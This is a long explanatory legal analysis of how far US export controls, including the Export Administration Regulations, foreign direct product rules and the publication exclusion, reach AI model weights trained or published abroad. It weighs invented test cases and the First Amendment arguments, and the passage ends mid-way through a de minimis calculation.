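# How far US export controls reach AI model weights trained or published abroad

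## The rules in outline and four test cases

United States export controls govern what may leave the country and where it may go afterwards. They cover machines, chips, software and technical knowledge. Since October 2022 the government has used them to keep the most advanced computing chips out of China, because developers need such chips in bulk to train artificial intelligence (AI). The Commerce Department wrote one rule for trained models in January 2025, never enforced it, and rescinded it on 19 November 2026. That leaves general rules, most of them older than the technology. It is not obvious how far they reach when a foreign company has trained a model abroad, or has put it on the internet for anyone to download.

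Any such control applies to a file of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A training program feeds the model text, split into word fragments called tokens, and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the model's prediction of the next token. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model or train it further without asking the developer. The January 2025 rule defined a weight as a numerical parameter that "helps determine the model's outputs in response to inputs", as quoted in the law firm King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025). Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.7 trillion parameters, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the file is 2.7 terabytes, which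 fits on a single hard drive.

Many developers keep their weights private, so customers send questions to the developer's servers and never receive the weights. Other developers, including Moonshot, let anyone download theirs. The press calls such models "open-weight", but the export rules have a narrower test of what counts as published.

### How the Export Administration Regulations work

The relevant rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods, software and technology, including "dual-use" items that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, says the act grants power to regulate both exports and certain high-risk activities of Americans.

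Anyone applying the EAR has to answer four questions in the order given by the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR*: whether the item is subject to the EAR, how it is classified, whether it needs a license, and whether an exception removes that need.

The regulations cover items and activities that are "subject to the EAR". A company whose item and activity both fall outside that category has no obligations under them. Many ordinary goods are subject to the EAR but can be exported without a license, although being subject to the EAR and needing a license are easy to confuse.

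Items under another agency's exclusive control, such as the many weapons controlled by the State Department, are subject to that agency's rules instead of the EAR. Technology and software that count as public under the EAR are also excluded, except for some encryption software and for files that a machine can use to make a gun. Any other item is subject to the EAR while it is in the United States. An item abroad is subject to the EAR only if it has an American connection through its origin, content or production, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*.

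The simplest rule is based on origin. An American item stays subject to the EAR wherever it is. If a German factory bought a machine tool from Ohio ten years ago, the EAR still apply when the factory sells it to Brazil.

A foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if its controlled American content (parts, software or technology) makes up more than 25 percent of its value for most destinations, or more than 10 percent for a few, such as Iran and North Korea. At or below that share, the *de minimis* rule exempts the item, but BIS allows no exempt share for some sensitive items.

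The rules based on how an item was produced reach furthest. A foreign direct product rule makes a foreign-made item subject to the EAR because it was made with specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment is itself the product of such technology. The EAR contain several of these rules, each covering its own list of products and its own destinations or users. For example, a factory in Taiwan makes Nvidia data-centre chips using equipment derived from American technology. The chips are on the US control list, and the direct product rule for advanced computing covers listed chips bound for anywhere in the world. A chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia is therefore subject to the EAR, although it has never been in the United States.

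Congress authorised this reach in section 1753 of ECRA, the authority BIS cites in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The section allows controls on exports, reexports (from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers (to a new user or use within one foreign country). Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a "deemed export". The controls do not require foreign governments' consent, and a company that obeys the EAR must still obey its own country's law. The rules have force abroad mostly because BIS can issue an order barring a foreign firm from trade in items subject to the EAR, which few technology companies could ignore.

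The part of the EAR on scope sets out how far BIS has used its statutory power, which may be less than the power it has. BIS therefore might not need a new statute to cover weights that the EAR do not cover today.

An item subject to the EAR needs a classification. Each entry on the Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and such items that fit no entry are labeled EAR99. The ECCN for certain closed model weights was 4E091, where 4 stands for computers and E for technology. BIS deleted that entry in November 2026. The list now has no entry written for weights, though a broader one might still cover a particular file.

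Each ECCN has a reason for control, such as national security, and a table called the Country Chart shows whether that reason requires a license for a given destination. The EAR also sort countries into groups. The rules on chips refer repeatedly to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. EAR99 items are not subject to the chart, but they are still subject to checks on who will receive them and for what purpose. Even an EAR99 item usually needs a license if the recipient is on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign parties whom nobody may supply with items subject to the EAR without a BIS license. BIS can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a license for specified transactions.

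The last step is to check for a license exception. Each exception has its own conditions, and exceptions seldom override the restrictions on end users and end uses. A company with no exception available must apply for a license, and BIS often announces in advance how it will review applications, for instance with a presumption of denial for China.

The EAR separately restricts certain activities of "US persons", meaning citizens and permanent residents anywhere, entities organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. Among other things, these restrictions cover support for weapons of mass destruction, missiles and some military-intelligence work, and, since October 2022, support for developing or producing the most advanced chips in China. They can bind US persons even when the technology involved is public and therefore not itself subject to the EAR.

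### Five routes and five dates

The government can try to control weights abroad in five ways. It can treat the weights as an item subject to the EAR and require a license to move them. It can control chips so that a foreign developer cannot buy or rent the computing power for training. It can forbid Americans to help the developer, wherever they live. It can restrict American investment in the developer under Treasury Department rules. Or it can blacklist the developer through the Entity List or financial sanctions. The administration has considered adding Chinese AI labs to the Entity List, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

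Only a control on the item applies to the weights file itself. The other routes apply to the people, money and machines around it, so they still matter where the EAR do not cover the weights.

The law has moved quickly, and much commentary describes rules that no longer exist or never took effect. Five dates help to place it:

- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), with worldwide licensing for advanced chips and the first control written for model weights.
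- May 2025: the Commerce Department announces that it will not enforce the rule and plans to rescind it, as GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) recounts.
- June 2026: Commerce sends the American developer Anthropic an is-informed letter that requires a license before any foreign person receives its Mythos and Fable models, a step that the law firm Mayer Brown calls unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).
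- July 2026: Moonshot publishes Kimi K3's weights amid American threats of sanctions or an Entity List designation, the subject of Caixin Global's *Moonshot Open Sources Kimi K3 as US China AI Tensions Intensify* (2026).
- November 2026: BIS removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, and adds a control on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

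The July threats rest on an accusation of "distillation", which means training one model on another's answers. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, alleged that Moonshot had done this with Anthropic's Fable. Caixin Global reports that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American allegations as baseless. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), uses "super intelligence (SI)" where the agency used to write "AI", but the new name does not indicate a new class of system.

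### Four test cases

The cases below are invented, but each resembles something companies do or could easily do. They differ in who trains the model, where, on whose chips, and what happens to the weights afterwards.

In Case A, a French company trains a model from scratch in France, on Nvidia chips, and keeps the weights private. France is a close ally and was one of the 18 partner countries that the January 2025 rule favoured. The model is large. It has 500 billion active parameters, meaning the parameters that take part in processing any one token (many big models use only a fraction of their weights at a time), and the company trains it on 70 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of training compute is

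operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens.

The 6 comes from counting arithmetic. For each token, each active parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. For Case A that gives

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (7 × 10¹³) = 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

The January 2025 rule applied only above 10²⁶ operations, and the French model took about twice that to train. The same model would have been at the threshold if trained on about 33 trillion tokens. The formula is rough and leaves out, for example, abandoned runs, so a developer close to a legal threshold would need a more careful count.

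In Case B, a Chinese company trains its model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia and then publishes the weights. It rents time on the chips from a data centre and sends its instructions over the internet, so no chip enters China. In November 2026, BIS added a license requirement for advanced chips for five countries, including Malaysia, citing the risk of diversion. The case does not specify whether the chips arrived before or after that change, because the date may affect the answer.

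In Case C, a Chinese company trains a model in China on chips from Huawei, the Chinese technology group, and publishes the weights. This model looks the furthest of the four from American jurisdiction, because the developer, the training site and the chip designer are all Chinese. That does not fully settle the question, since a chip designed in China may still have been made with American tools or equipment.

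In Case D, an American developer has supplied an Emirati company with the weights of a closed model that it has never published. The company holds the weights lawfully and fine-tunes them. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as legal documents in Arabic, and changes the weights while keeping most of the effect of the original training. The United Arab Emirates currently has unusually good standing. On 10 July 2026 BIS moved it into the favoured Country Group A:5 and gave its government and approved companies license-free access to advanced chips. Other buyers there still need a license. Under the terms in the Federal Register, two of the approved Emirati AI companies must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again. The company in Case D is neither of these and stays Emirati.

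The fine-tuned file could count as an altered American item, a foreign item with American content, or a new foreign product. Under a note in the January 2025 rule, the foreign-produced weights within the rule's scope included fine-tuned weights (archived in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). That note was removed with the rest of the weights rule in November 2026.

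## Whether publication takes weights outside the rules

If anyone may download a weights file and pass it on, the EAR generally do not cover that file, regardless of where the developer trained it or on whose chips. A company wondering whether it may send Kimi K3's weights to a customer in Vietnam would first check whether they are published on those terms, because that might well settle the question.

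The exclusion is in two sections of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Section 734.3(b)(3), as BIS reproduces it, removes from the regulations information and software that are "published, as described in § 734.7", along with neighbouring categories such as the results of fundamental research. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the August 2026 text of eCFR, the government's online edition of the code, treats unclassified technology or software (that is, not a state secret) as published once it has been "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The section's examples include subscriptions, libraries, open conferences and "posting on the Internet on sites available to the public". The wording dates from BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), so its drafters are very unlikely to have had language models in mind.

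Weights on a public download site easily fit the internet example. The exclusion covers both "technology", as BIS classified weights in 2025, and "software", so it makes little difference which they are. Even if weights were neither, only numbers, they would not be subject to the EAR, because a note to section 734.3 leaves out information that doesn't meet the definition of technology.

The January 2025 rule left this exclusion in place. BIS aimed the new entry, ECCN 4E091, at "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". Published weights stayed outside it, and so did most models that other developers derived from them. A derived model came under control only if the extra training exceeded a limit, which the National Law Review set out. With C for the operations used to train the most advanced published model, the limit was

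the larger of 2.5 × 10²⁵ and 0.25 × C.

The two figures are equal when C is 10²⁶. If the best published model had taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the limit would have been 5 × 10²⁵. Ordinary fine-tuning takes far less computation. Training a published model with 500 billion active parameters on another billion tokens takes about 3 × 10²¹ operations, less than one eight-thousandth of the lower figure.

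Publication also loosened the control on private models. The entry did not cover a closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most advanced published model. Developers could ask BIS to confirm that a model was below this threshold, with capability measured by an average of widely used benchmarks, according to the text that AGORA archived. That text did not limit the comparison to American models, so a capable enough model published in China could have freed some closed American models from the license requirement.

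The same rule set security conditions for data centres whose operators wanted easier access to chips. BIS added that nothing in those conditions should "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". An operator that had promised to secure weights on dedicated machines could therefore still serve a developer who chose to release them. The general exclusion is older than the 2025 rule and remained in effect after that rule was removed.

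### Hard cases

Many "open" models have licenses that are not fully open. Moonshot's license for Kimi K3 limits large companies that host the model. Since Llama 2, Meta has required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. It also withheld the license for its Llama 3.2 image models from people and companies based in the European Union. Section 734.7 does not define "restrictions upon its further dissemination", and on a strict reading any of these terms might count as such a restriction.

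That reading would exclude library books and paid journals, which the regulation itself lists as examples of published material, because copyright stops readers from freely copying and reselling both. The more sensible reading is that a restriction matters only if it keeps the information itself from circulating, as a confidentiality agreement does. Weights whose license limits hosting would then still count as published, because a host sells the model's answers and need not hand out the file. Meta's European exclusion is a harder case because it denies a whole region the right to redistribute the weights, though everyone else could still pass them on. Weights under a license that forbade all redistribution would probably not count as published. Developers cannot easily get certainty on this point, because under section 734.3(d) they may not rely on a BIS classification or advisory opinion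 as a determination that an item is subject to the EAR.

Some developers set conditions for downloading their weights. A subscription counts as publication if it is "available without restriction to any individual who desires to obtain or purchase" the material, which suggests that developers may charge a price, require registration or ask users to accept terms. Choosing among applicants, however, restricts who can obtain the weights. Meta approved researchers case by case when it released its first LLaMA model in February 2023, so the weights were probably not published in the EAR's sense. Somebody posted them on a file-sharing network about a week later.

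Leaked weights may count as published, because section 734.7 requires that a file be available to the public but sets no condition on who made it available. The State Department's arms regulations are stricter, counting a general public release only if the responsible agency approved it first. BIS has no such condition, which favours treating leaked weights as published. However, a thief has no power to lift the owner's restrictions, and BIS did write "intentional" into its 2025 data-centre conditions. A cautious company would not build a business on a leaked file. The leaker is in a worse position, because any transfer abroad before the posting involved a file that was still private. Weights that a foreign intelligence service steals and keeps to itself have not been published.

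If a hospital in Lyon downloads Kimi K3, trains it further on patient records and does not publish the result, the exclusion covers the original weights but not the hospital's version. Because that version was made abroad from a Chinese model, the EAR apply to it only through some American connection. If a hospital in Boston did the same work, its unpublished weights would be subject to the EAR from the start because they would be in the United States, though exporting them to most destinations usually would not require a license.

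### The public file and the act of publishing

The power to control a file that is already public is separate from the power to require a license before anyone publishes it. Under section 734.7, the government gives up the first power, with a few exceptions. A practical reason not to want that power is also that developers lose control of weights on release, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Khawam concludes that export controls can work only at other chokepoints.

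Before release, an American developer's weights are in the United States and subject to the EAR, and posting them gives foreigners access. The usual reading is that posting needs no license, because the step that would count as an export also makes the file public. Earlier transfers have less protection. The regulation protects manuscripts, datasets and algorithms that an author sends to editors, co-authors or conference organisers intending to publish them, but it does not mention a foreign hosting company that receives a model a week early to prepare for launch.

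BIS might also try to stop a release with an is-informed letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June 2026, but whether such a letter could override the exclusion is unsettled. A foreign developer's weights may not be subject to the EAR even before publication. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma 2026) reports that Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. The weights were unpublished for those eleven days, but BIS could have required a license only if something else had already made them subject to the EAR. A requirement to get permission before publishing would therefore fall mainly on American developers.

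### Encryption as the precedent

BIS can control published code, and it has done so with encryption. Section 734.7(b) keeps published encryption software within the EAR unless it meets special conditions. The State Department once treated such software as a munition. When President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department in 1996, his executive order based the control on what the software could do rather than on any information it conveyed.

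Under this theory, a printed book of encryption source code is outside the EAR, while the same code in electronic form remains inside, as BIS still notes in section 734.3. In the 1990s supporters of the encryption program PGP exploited the difference by exporting its source code as printed books, which volunteers in Europe scanned back into working software. In 2000 the Commerce Department let people post encryption source code if they notified the government of the web address. In 2021 BIS dropped the notice requirement for code that uses standard cryptography.

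A second exception, in effect since 2020, covers files that are ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a gun. Weights are more like these files than like a textbook, because computers use them directly and people hardly read them. BIS could likewise add weights to the exceptions in section 734.7, probably along with a new entry on the control list. Publication would then no longer exempt weights, but those made abroad would still need an American connection to fall under the rules. The history of encryption is also discouraging, because the control on public code shrank within a few years to little more than a notice by email.

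### Whether weights are speech

The main legal objection to licensing publication is based on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". The objection depends on four premises: that computer code can be speech, that weights are enough like code to share its protection, that requiring a license before publication is a prior restraint (a restriction that stops speech before it happens), and that this restraint fails the test courts would apply.

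Support for treating code as speech comes from the encryption cases. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper and the source code, the form of a program that programmers write and read, but the government required a license. A federal district court agreed with him in 1996 that source code is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held that the licensing scheme gave officials too much discretion and too few procedural limits. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, read the panel as denying protection to object code, the compiled form that machines run, but the panel ruled only on source code and declined to hold that all software is expressive. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules and the rehearing never took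 place, so *Bernstein* is not binding on any court.

*Junger v. Daley* has more legal force because it binds federal courts in Ohio and three nearby states. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but it sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

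Scholars disagree most about whether First Amendment protection for source code extends to weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that it does not, because people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine. Mark and Scher similarly think that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. The opposing argument, made in a Lawfare essay, is that language models are themselves "pure speech", because developers make them out of human expression to model human expression, and that restrictions on them should face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in constitutional law.

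Other writers start from what models produce. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold 2026) argues that the outputs are protected, partly because companies make expressive choices when they select training data and set a model's guardrails. Salib replies that speech is protected only if it has a protected speaker, but allows weaker protection for tools that help people speak or listen, such as the law gives loudspeakers. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* likewise denies that a chatbot's opinions are communications from one human to another, but accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional.

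Rozenshtein has the stronger argument about the comparison with *Bernstein* and *Junger*. Both decisions depend on programmers reading source code, and people can't learn ideas by reading 2.7 trillion numbers. Researchers do study weights with software tools, which gives the other side some support. But even if a court accepted that weights are speech, it might still uphold the controls. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

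If weights count as speech, the procedure for licensing them matters. Mark and Scher distinguish "classic" prior restraints, such as classifying AI research as secret, from "administrative" ones, such as approving models before release. Courts presume classic restraints unconstitutional but can accept administrative ones with the safeguards the Supreme Court set out in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film-censorship case: a quick decision, prompt review by a court, and the burden of proof on the government. Export licensing fits these requirements poorly because ECRA exempts BIS's decisions from the ordinary judicial review of agency action. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building the safeguards into any licensing scheme regardless. That seems prudent, because a court could strike down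 a scheme that lacks them without deciding whether weights are speech. Mark and Scher also think an approval system for models would need a new act of Congress, because courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a question of such importance.

The last premise depends on evidence. A court that followed *Corley* would ask whether the license requirement serves a substantial interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. National security is easily a substantial interest, but the government would have a harder time justifying the extent of the restriction if a comparable model were already available from abroad. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* raises a similar question for policymakers, asking whether restricting access to one provider controls a capability or only determines who has to look for it elsewhere.

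Foreign publishers have a much weaker First Amendment claim. In 2020 the Supreme Court held, in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society*, that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a company in Beijing that posts weights from there could not make the claim at all.

An American who wants to download the file has a stronger First Amendment claim. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that required people to request foreign communist propaganda before the post office would deliver it. Barthold relies on the same right to receive information "regardless of source". That right would cover weights only if the First Amendment protects weights or their use to generate text, which is disputed. The Court has also become more willing to defer to the government on national security. In January 2025 it upheld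 the law forcing TikTok's sale, assuming without deciding that the law burdened speech. In practice, the EAR seldom affect the downloader because they restrict exports rather than imports. A ban on downloading would need another legal authority, such as sanctions law, which has its own exemption for informational materials.

### Whether the exclusion defeats the purpose

Critics have objected since January 2025 that the exclusion for published weights left the weight control with little effect. *The Open Weight Paradox* compares the control to restricting access to a factory after the blueprints have gone online. It argues that AI capability spreads mostly through fine-tuning and deploying existing models, which costs far less than creating one. However, it offers little hope of a remedy, because nobody can recall published weights and there are real constitutional barriers.

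BIS designed the 2025 rule to protect the lead that closed models had over published ones. Once a published model is as good as a closed one, requiring a license for the closed one protects very little, so the threshold rose with each advance in published models. Excluding published weights was consistent with that purpose, but it made the control's value depend on the size of the lead, which strong releases such as Kimi K3 reduce.

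Some who accept that there is a gap do not want export controls to fill it. An essay in Just Security predicts that controls on open models would be "porous and ineffective", and proposes that developers choose how to release each model according to its risks. A 2026 essay in the same publication warns that shutting down American open releases would send governments, universities and startups to Chinese models instead. This is a strong argument against restricting American publishers, but it doesn't address how to deal with the Chinese weights themselves.

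The federal government has mostly left published models alone. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, earlier advised the government to collect evidence on their risks and compare it with set thresholds before changing course. In August 2026 the White House left open models out of its voluntary framework for testing advanced AI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* says banning open models is a terrible idea but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. The government could easily impose such a duty on a company in California, but a developer in Beijing with no American business could ignore it.

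### Cases B and C

In Case B, the Chinese company trained on Nvidia chips in Malaysia and then published the weights. If its license lets people pass the file on, the released weights are outside the EAR, even if every chip in the data centre was subject to the EAR. A firm in Brazil could send the file to a firm in China without a BIS license. The exclusion covers only what the company released, not saved versions from earlier in training, a larger model that it kept back or any private fine-tune. Publication also does not excuse an unlawful supply of chips to the data centre. Before release, section 734.7 did not exclude the weights on the Malaysian servers, so their status during that period depends on whether training on those chips legally made them an American product.

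The result is the same in Case C, and less open to dispute. Even if BIS ended the exclusion for published weights, it would still need a connection to the United States to require a license.

The French and Emirati companies in Cases A and D keep their weights private, so publication cannot take those weights outside the rules. Whether the rules apply depends entirely on the American connection.

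## When weights made abroad count as products of American technology

Whether US export controls reach weights that a developer keeps private depends first on where the servers are. If a French company rents servers in Virginia for its training run, the weights are created in the United States, and sending a copy to Paris is an ordinary US export. If the servers are in France, the weights' only link to the United States may be the origin of the chips. BIS then needs a foreign direct product rule to control the weights.

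### The technology test and the plant test

The EAR define a direct product as the "immediate product" of using technology or software. If an engineer in Taiwan lays out a chip with listed American design software, the design file is a direct product and passes the technology test.

The plant test requires the foreign factory or a "major component" of it to be the direct product of listed American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a major component as equipment essential to producing an item, including testing equipment. One such machine is enough, even if it only checks finished goods.

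The oldest foreign direct product rule dates from 1959 and covers a fairly narrow set of national-security items bound for countries such as China. BIS began writing much broader rules because of Huawei. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could keep making Huawei's chips because American content was a small share of their value. In May 2020 BIS extended the EAR to chip designs that Huawei produced with American software, and to chips that foreign factories made from those designs on American-derived equipment. Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed. BIS closed that gap in August 2020, and the rule now covers any foreign item that meets the technology or plant test if Huawei is buying, receiving or using it.

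After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, BIS aimed similar rules at Russia as a whole and at its military. In October 2022 it added three more, for advanced chips, Chinese supercomputers and a group of Chinese companies on the Entity List. A rule for chipmaking machines followed in December 2024. These rules mainly covered hardware and the know-how for making it. In January 2025 BIS applied the plant test to AI model weights, which a computer produces.

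### The January 2025 weights rule

BIS said it extended the controls to weights made abroad because training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations required advanced chips, and many foreign developers were using chips derived from American technology. The new section 734.9(l) made foreign weights subject to the EAR if they met two conditions. They had to fit entry 4E091, and they had to come from a plant, or a major component of one, that was outside the United States, was itself subject to the EAR, and appeared in a list of entries for advanced chips and computers.

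Developers had to count the operations used in the first long training run and every later round, including fine-tuning, towards the entry's threshold of 10²⁶. They could leave out those used to collect and prepare data.

In the unusual clause on plants, BIS treated the data centre as a factory, the chips and servers as its essential equipment, and the weights as its output. This works only if the chips are subject to the EAR while they are in the foreign data centre, which for many chips depends on another direct product rule. For example, section 734.9(h), the advanced computing rule, covers an Nvidia chip from Taiwan. If a data centre in France trained a model on that chip, section 734.9(l) brought the weights under the EAR too.

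Before 2025, this chain had a gap. Section 734.9(h) covered chips bound for China and certain other countries, or for companies headquartered in the most restricted ones, so a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to a French buyer could fall outside it. BIS changed the destination to "worldwide" in the same package. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* says the change was meant to match the new worldwide controls on chips, but the change also closed the gap for the weights rule.

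BIS set no minimum share of the computing that had to run on controlled chips. A developer that trained mostly on uncontrolled chips and finished the run on a few hundred Nvidia ones might well have fallen under the rule. Because the definition of a major component includes testing equipment, BIS could even have argued that running a model's final evaluations on Nvidia chips was enough. It never said whether it would make that argument.

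The note that kept fine-tuned weights within the rule also covered "quantization, or other techniques". Quantization stores each number with less precision. A model with 500 billion parameters takes up one terabyte at 16 bits per parameter and a quarter of that at 4 bits. Almost every number in the smaller file is different, so without the note a company might have called it a new product. The Bureau of Industry and Security added that a model already covered by the rule would remain covered even if the extra training was done on chips outside the list.

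The rule applied to weights bound for "any location worldwide", so handing the file to another company in the same city would have needed a license or an exception. Answering questions from customers abroad would have needed neither, because BIS put no new restriction on access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' programs send questions to a model.

Under the regulation itself, BIS would have reviewed applications with a presumption of denial only for recipients headquartered outside the United States and its 18 partner countries. The preamble is inconsistent about everyone else. One passage states a presumption of denial for every application, and another states a presumption of approval for the partners.

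Recipients inside the group would rarely have needed to apply for a license. The Artificial Intelligence Authorization exception covered companies that were headquartered, and whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in a partner country or the United States. They could receive weights anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, if they kept the file in a facility that met BIS's security standards. Under the standards that AGORA archived, any interface fast enough to leak the whole file within six months had to be a narrow, closely reviewed API. For a one-terabyte file, that means any connection faster than about 63 kilobytes per second, and almost any office network is faster than that.

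The threshold would also have risen with published models. If M is the number of operations needed to match the best of them by the most efficient published methods, the entry covered a closed model trained with T operations only if

T ≥ 10²⁶ and T ≥ M.

M could be much lower than the computation the publisher actually used, since a wasteful training run did not raise it. BIS also provided that M would not fall when training methods improved, so that a model free of the control one year would not become subject to it again the next.

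The main doubt about the rule is how far along a chain of production American jurisdiction can extend. If a data centre counts as a plant, then films rendered and drug molecules found using the same kinds of chips are its products too, and only the narrow wording of 4E091 kept them out. In BIS's favour, ECRA covers items subject to American jurisdiction without defining how close the connection must be, and advanced chips are far more important to a large training run than one testing machine is to a factory. But the American contribution is three steps away from the model, in technology for the equipment that made the chips that trained it. No court has considered the argument, because BIS never enforced the rule.

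### What the rescission removed

Companies did not have to comply with the weights rule until 15 May 2025, two days after the non-enforcement announcement that GAO later reviewed. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed it. A later administration might in theory take enforcement action over a transfer made in that period, though a company that had relied on the announcement would have a good defence.

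The rescission left no direct product rule that names weights. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept one part of the 2025 package, which applies section 734.9(h) to chips bound for anywhere in the world, and is taking comments on the November changes until 19 January 2027.

Section 734.9(h) covers advanced chips, computers that contain them, and technology for developing or producing either. Shipping an Nvidia chip from Taiwan to a French company still usually requires no license.

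Ordinary weights are not on the rule's product list, but those of a specialised model might be. If a company trained a model to design chips above the control threshold, BIS could argue that the weights are technology for developing those chips, which is on the list. That argument would be hard to make for a general model that contains some chip-design knowledge, because the EAR control only the technology peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled performance.

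Keeping the worldwide scope also makes the weights rule easier to bring back. The chips in French and Malaysian data centres are already subject to the EAR, so BIS would only need to add an entry to the control list and a paragraph to section 734.9. ECRA lets BIS issue both without first asking for public comment.

### Whether an older rule could reach weights

The Huawei rule and its 2022 successor for other Chinese companies most plausibly cover weights made abroad. They apply to companies marked on the Entity List with footnote 1 (Huawei and its listed affiliates) or footnote 4 (the others). Unlike section 734.9(h), they have no closed list of products. They cover a "foreign-produced item", which can be software or technology as well as a machine, so weights don't need their own entry.

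The Entity List's foreign direct product rules mainly restrict what goes to the listed company. They apply when the company is a party to a transaction, for example as purchaser, intermediate consignee, ultimate consignee or end user, which are all receiving roles. The examples are not a complete list, so a government lawyer could argue that a seller is also a party. But section 744.11, which contains the Entity List's license requirement, generally refers to the same receiving roles.

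The history of the Huawei rule supports the narrower reading. In May 2020 BIS expressly covered designs that Huawei itself had produced. The fact that Huawei had produced an item helped bring it under the EAR, but BIS required a license only when the exporter knew that the item was going to Huawei or a listed affiliate.

Suppose Huawei trains a model and gives the private weights to a bank in Thailand. On the better reading, the Entity List rules do not require a license for that transfer. If the bank fine-tunes the model and sends it back, the rules could apply because Huawei is now the recipient.

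These rules also cover inputs to what a listed company makes or orders. If a supplier uses foreign-made weights to help develop a component that Huawei has ordered, that use could fall under the rules even if Huawei never receives the weights. This is as close as the rules come to controlling what a listed company produces, and they do not by themselves make its published models controlled items.

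The weights must still meet either the technology test or the plant test. The technology test is unlikely to help BIS, because the listed software and technology are for chips, computers, telecommunications and, in some of the rules, encryption. Most developers train models with general programs such as PyTorch, which is published and therefore outside the EAR. The plant test is more likely to help BIS. An Nvidia chip is arguably the direct product of listed American design technology, and it is equipment the developer needed to produce the weights. If a data centre can be a plant under section 734.9(l), the word should probably have the same meaning in the earlier paragraphs of that section.

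BIS described chips and servers as major components "under this FDPR", meaning the new direct product rule. That wording, and BIS's need to write a new rule, could suggest that the existing rules did not reach weights. But the need for a new rule is weaker evidence than it seems, because BIS also wanted to control transfers worldwide, which the Entity List rules never did. A French laboratory that wanted to send private weights to Huawei should therefore not assume that the November rescission made the transfer safe. The risk is much lower for an ordinary customer.

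The range of companies treated as listed could also change. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties, then suspended the change. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. If the suspension ends, a developer would have to check a customer's owners as well as its name.

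The supercomputer rule has a similarly open product test, but it applies only to items for use in developing, producing, operating or maintaining a supercomputer in China or another arms-embargoed country. Its threshold of 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision, within a set volume, corresponds to about 3,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so a large AI cluster could qualify. But a model that runs on such a machine is not obviously used in operating it, as an operating system or a cooling controller is. The Russia rules reach further because they can cover many kinds of item bound for the country or its military, but they do not affect developers that sell elsewhere. The December 2024 rules cover only chipmaking equipment, so they do not reach model weights.

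### De minimis and a file of numbers

If no direct product rule applies, foreign-made weights could still fall under the EAR because they contain American technology. The calculation is

American share = value of controlled American content ÷ value of the foreign-made item.

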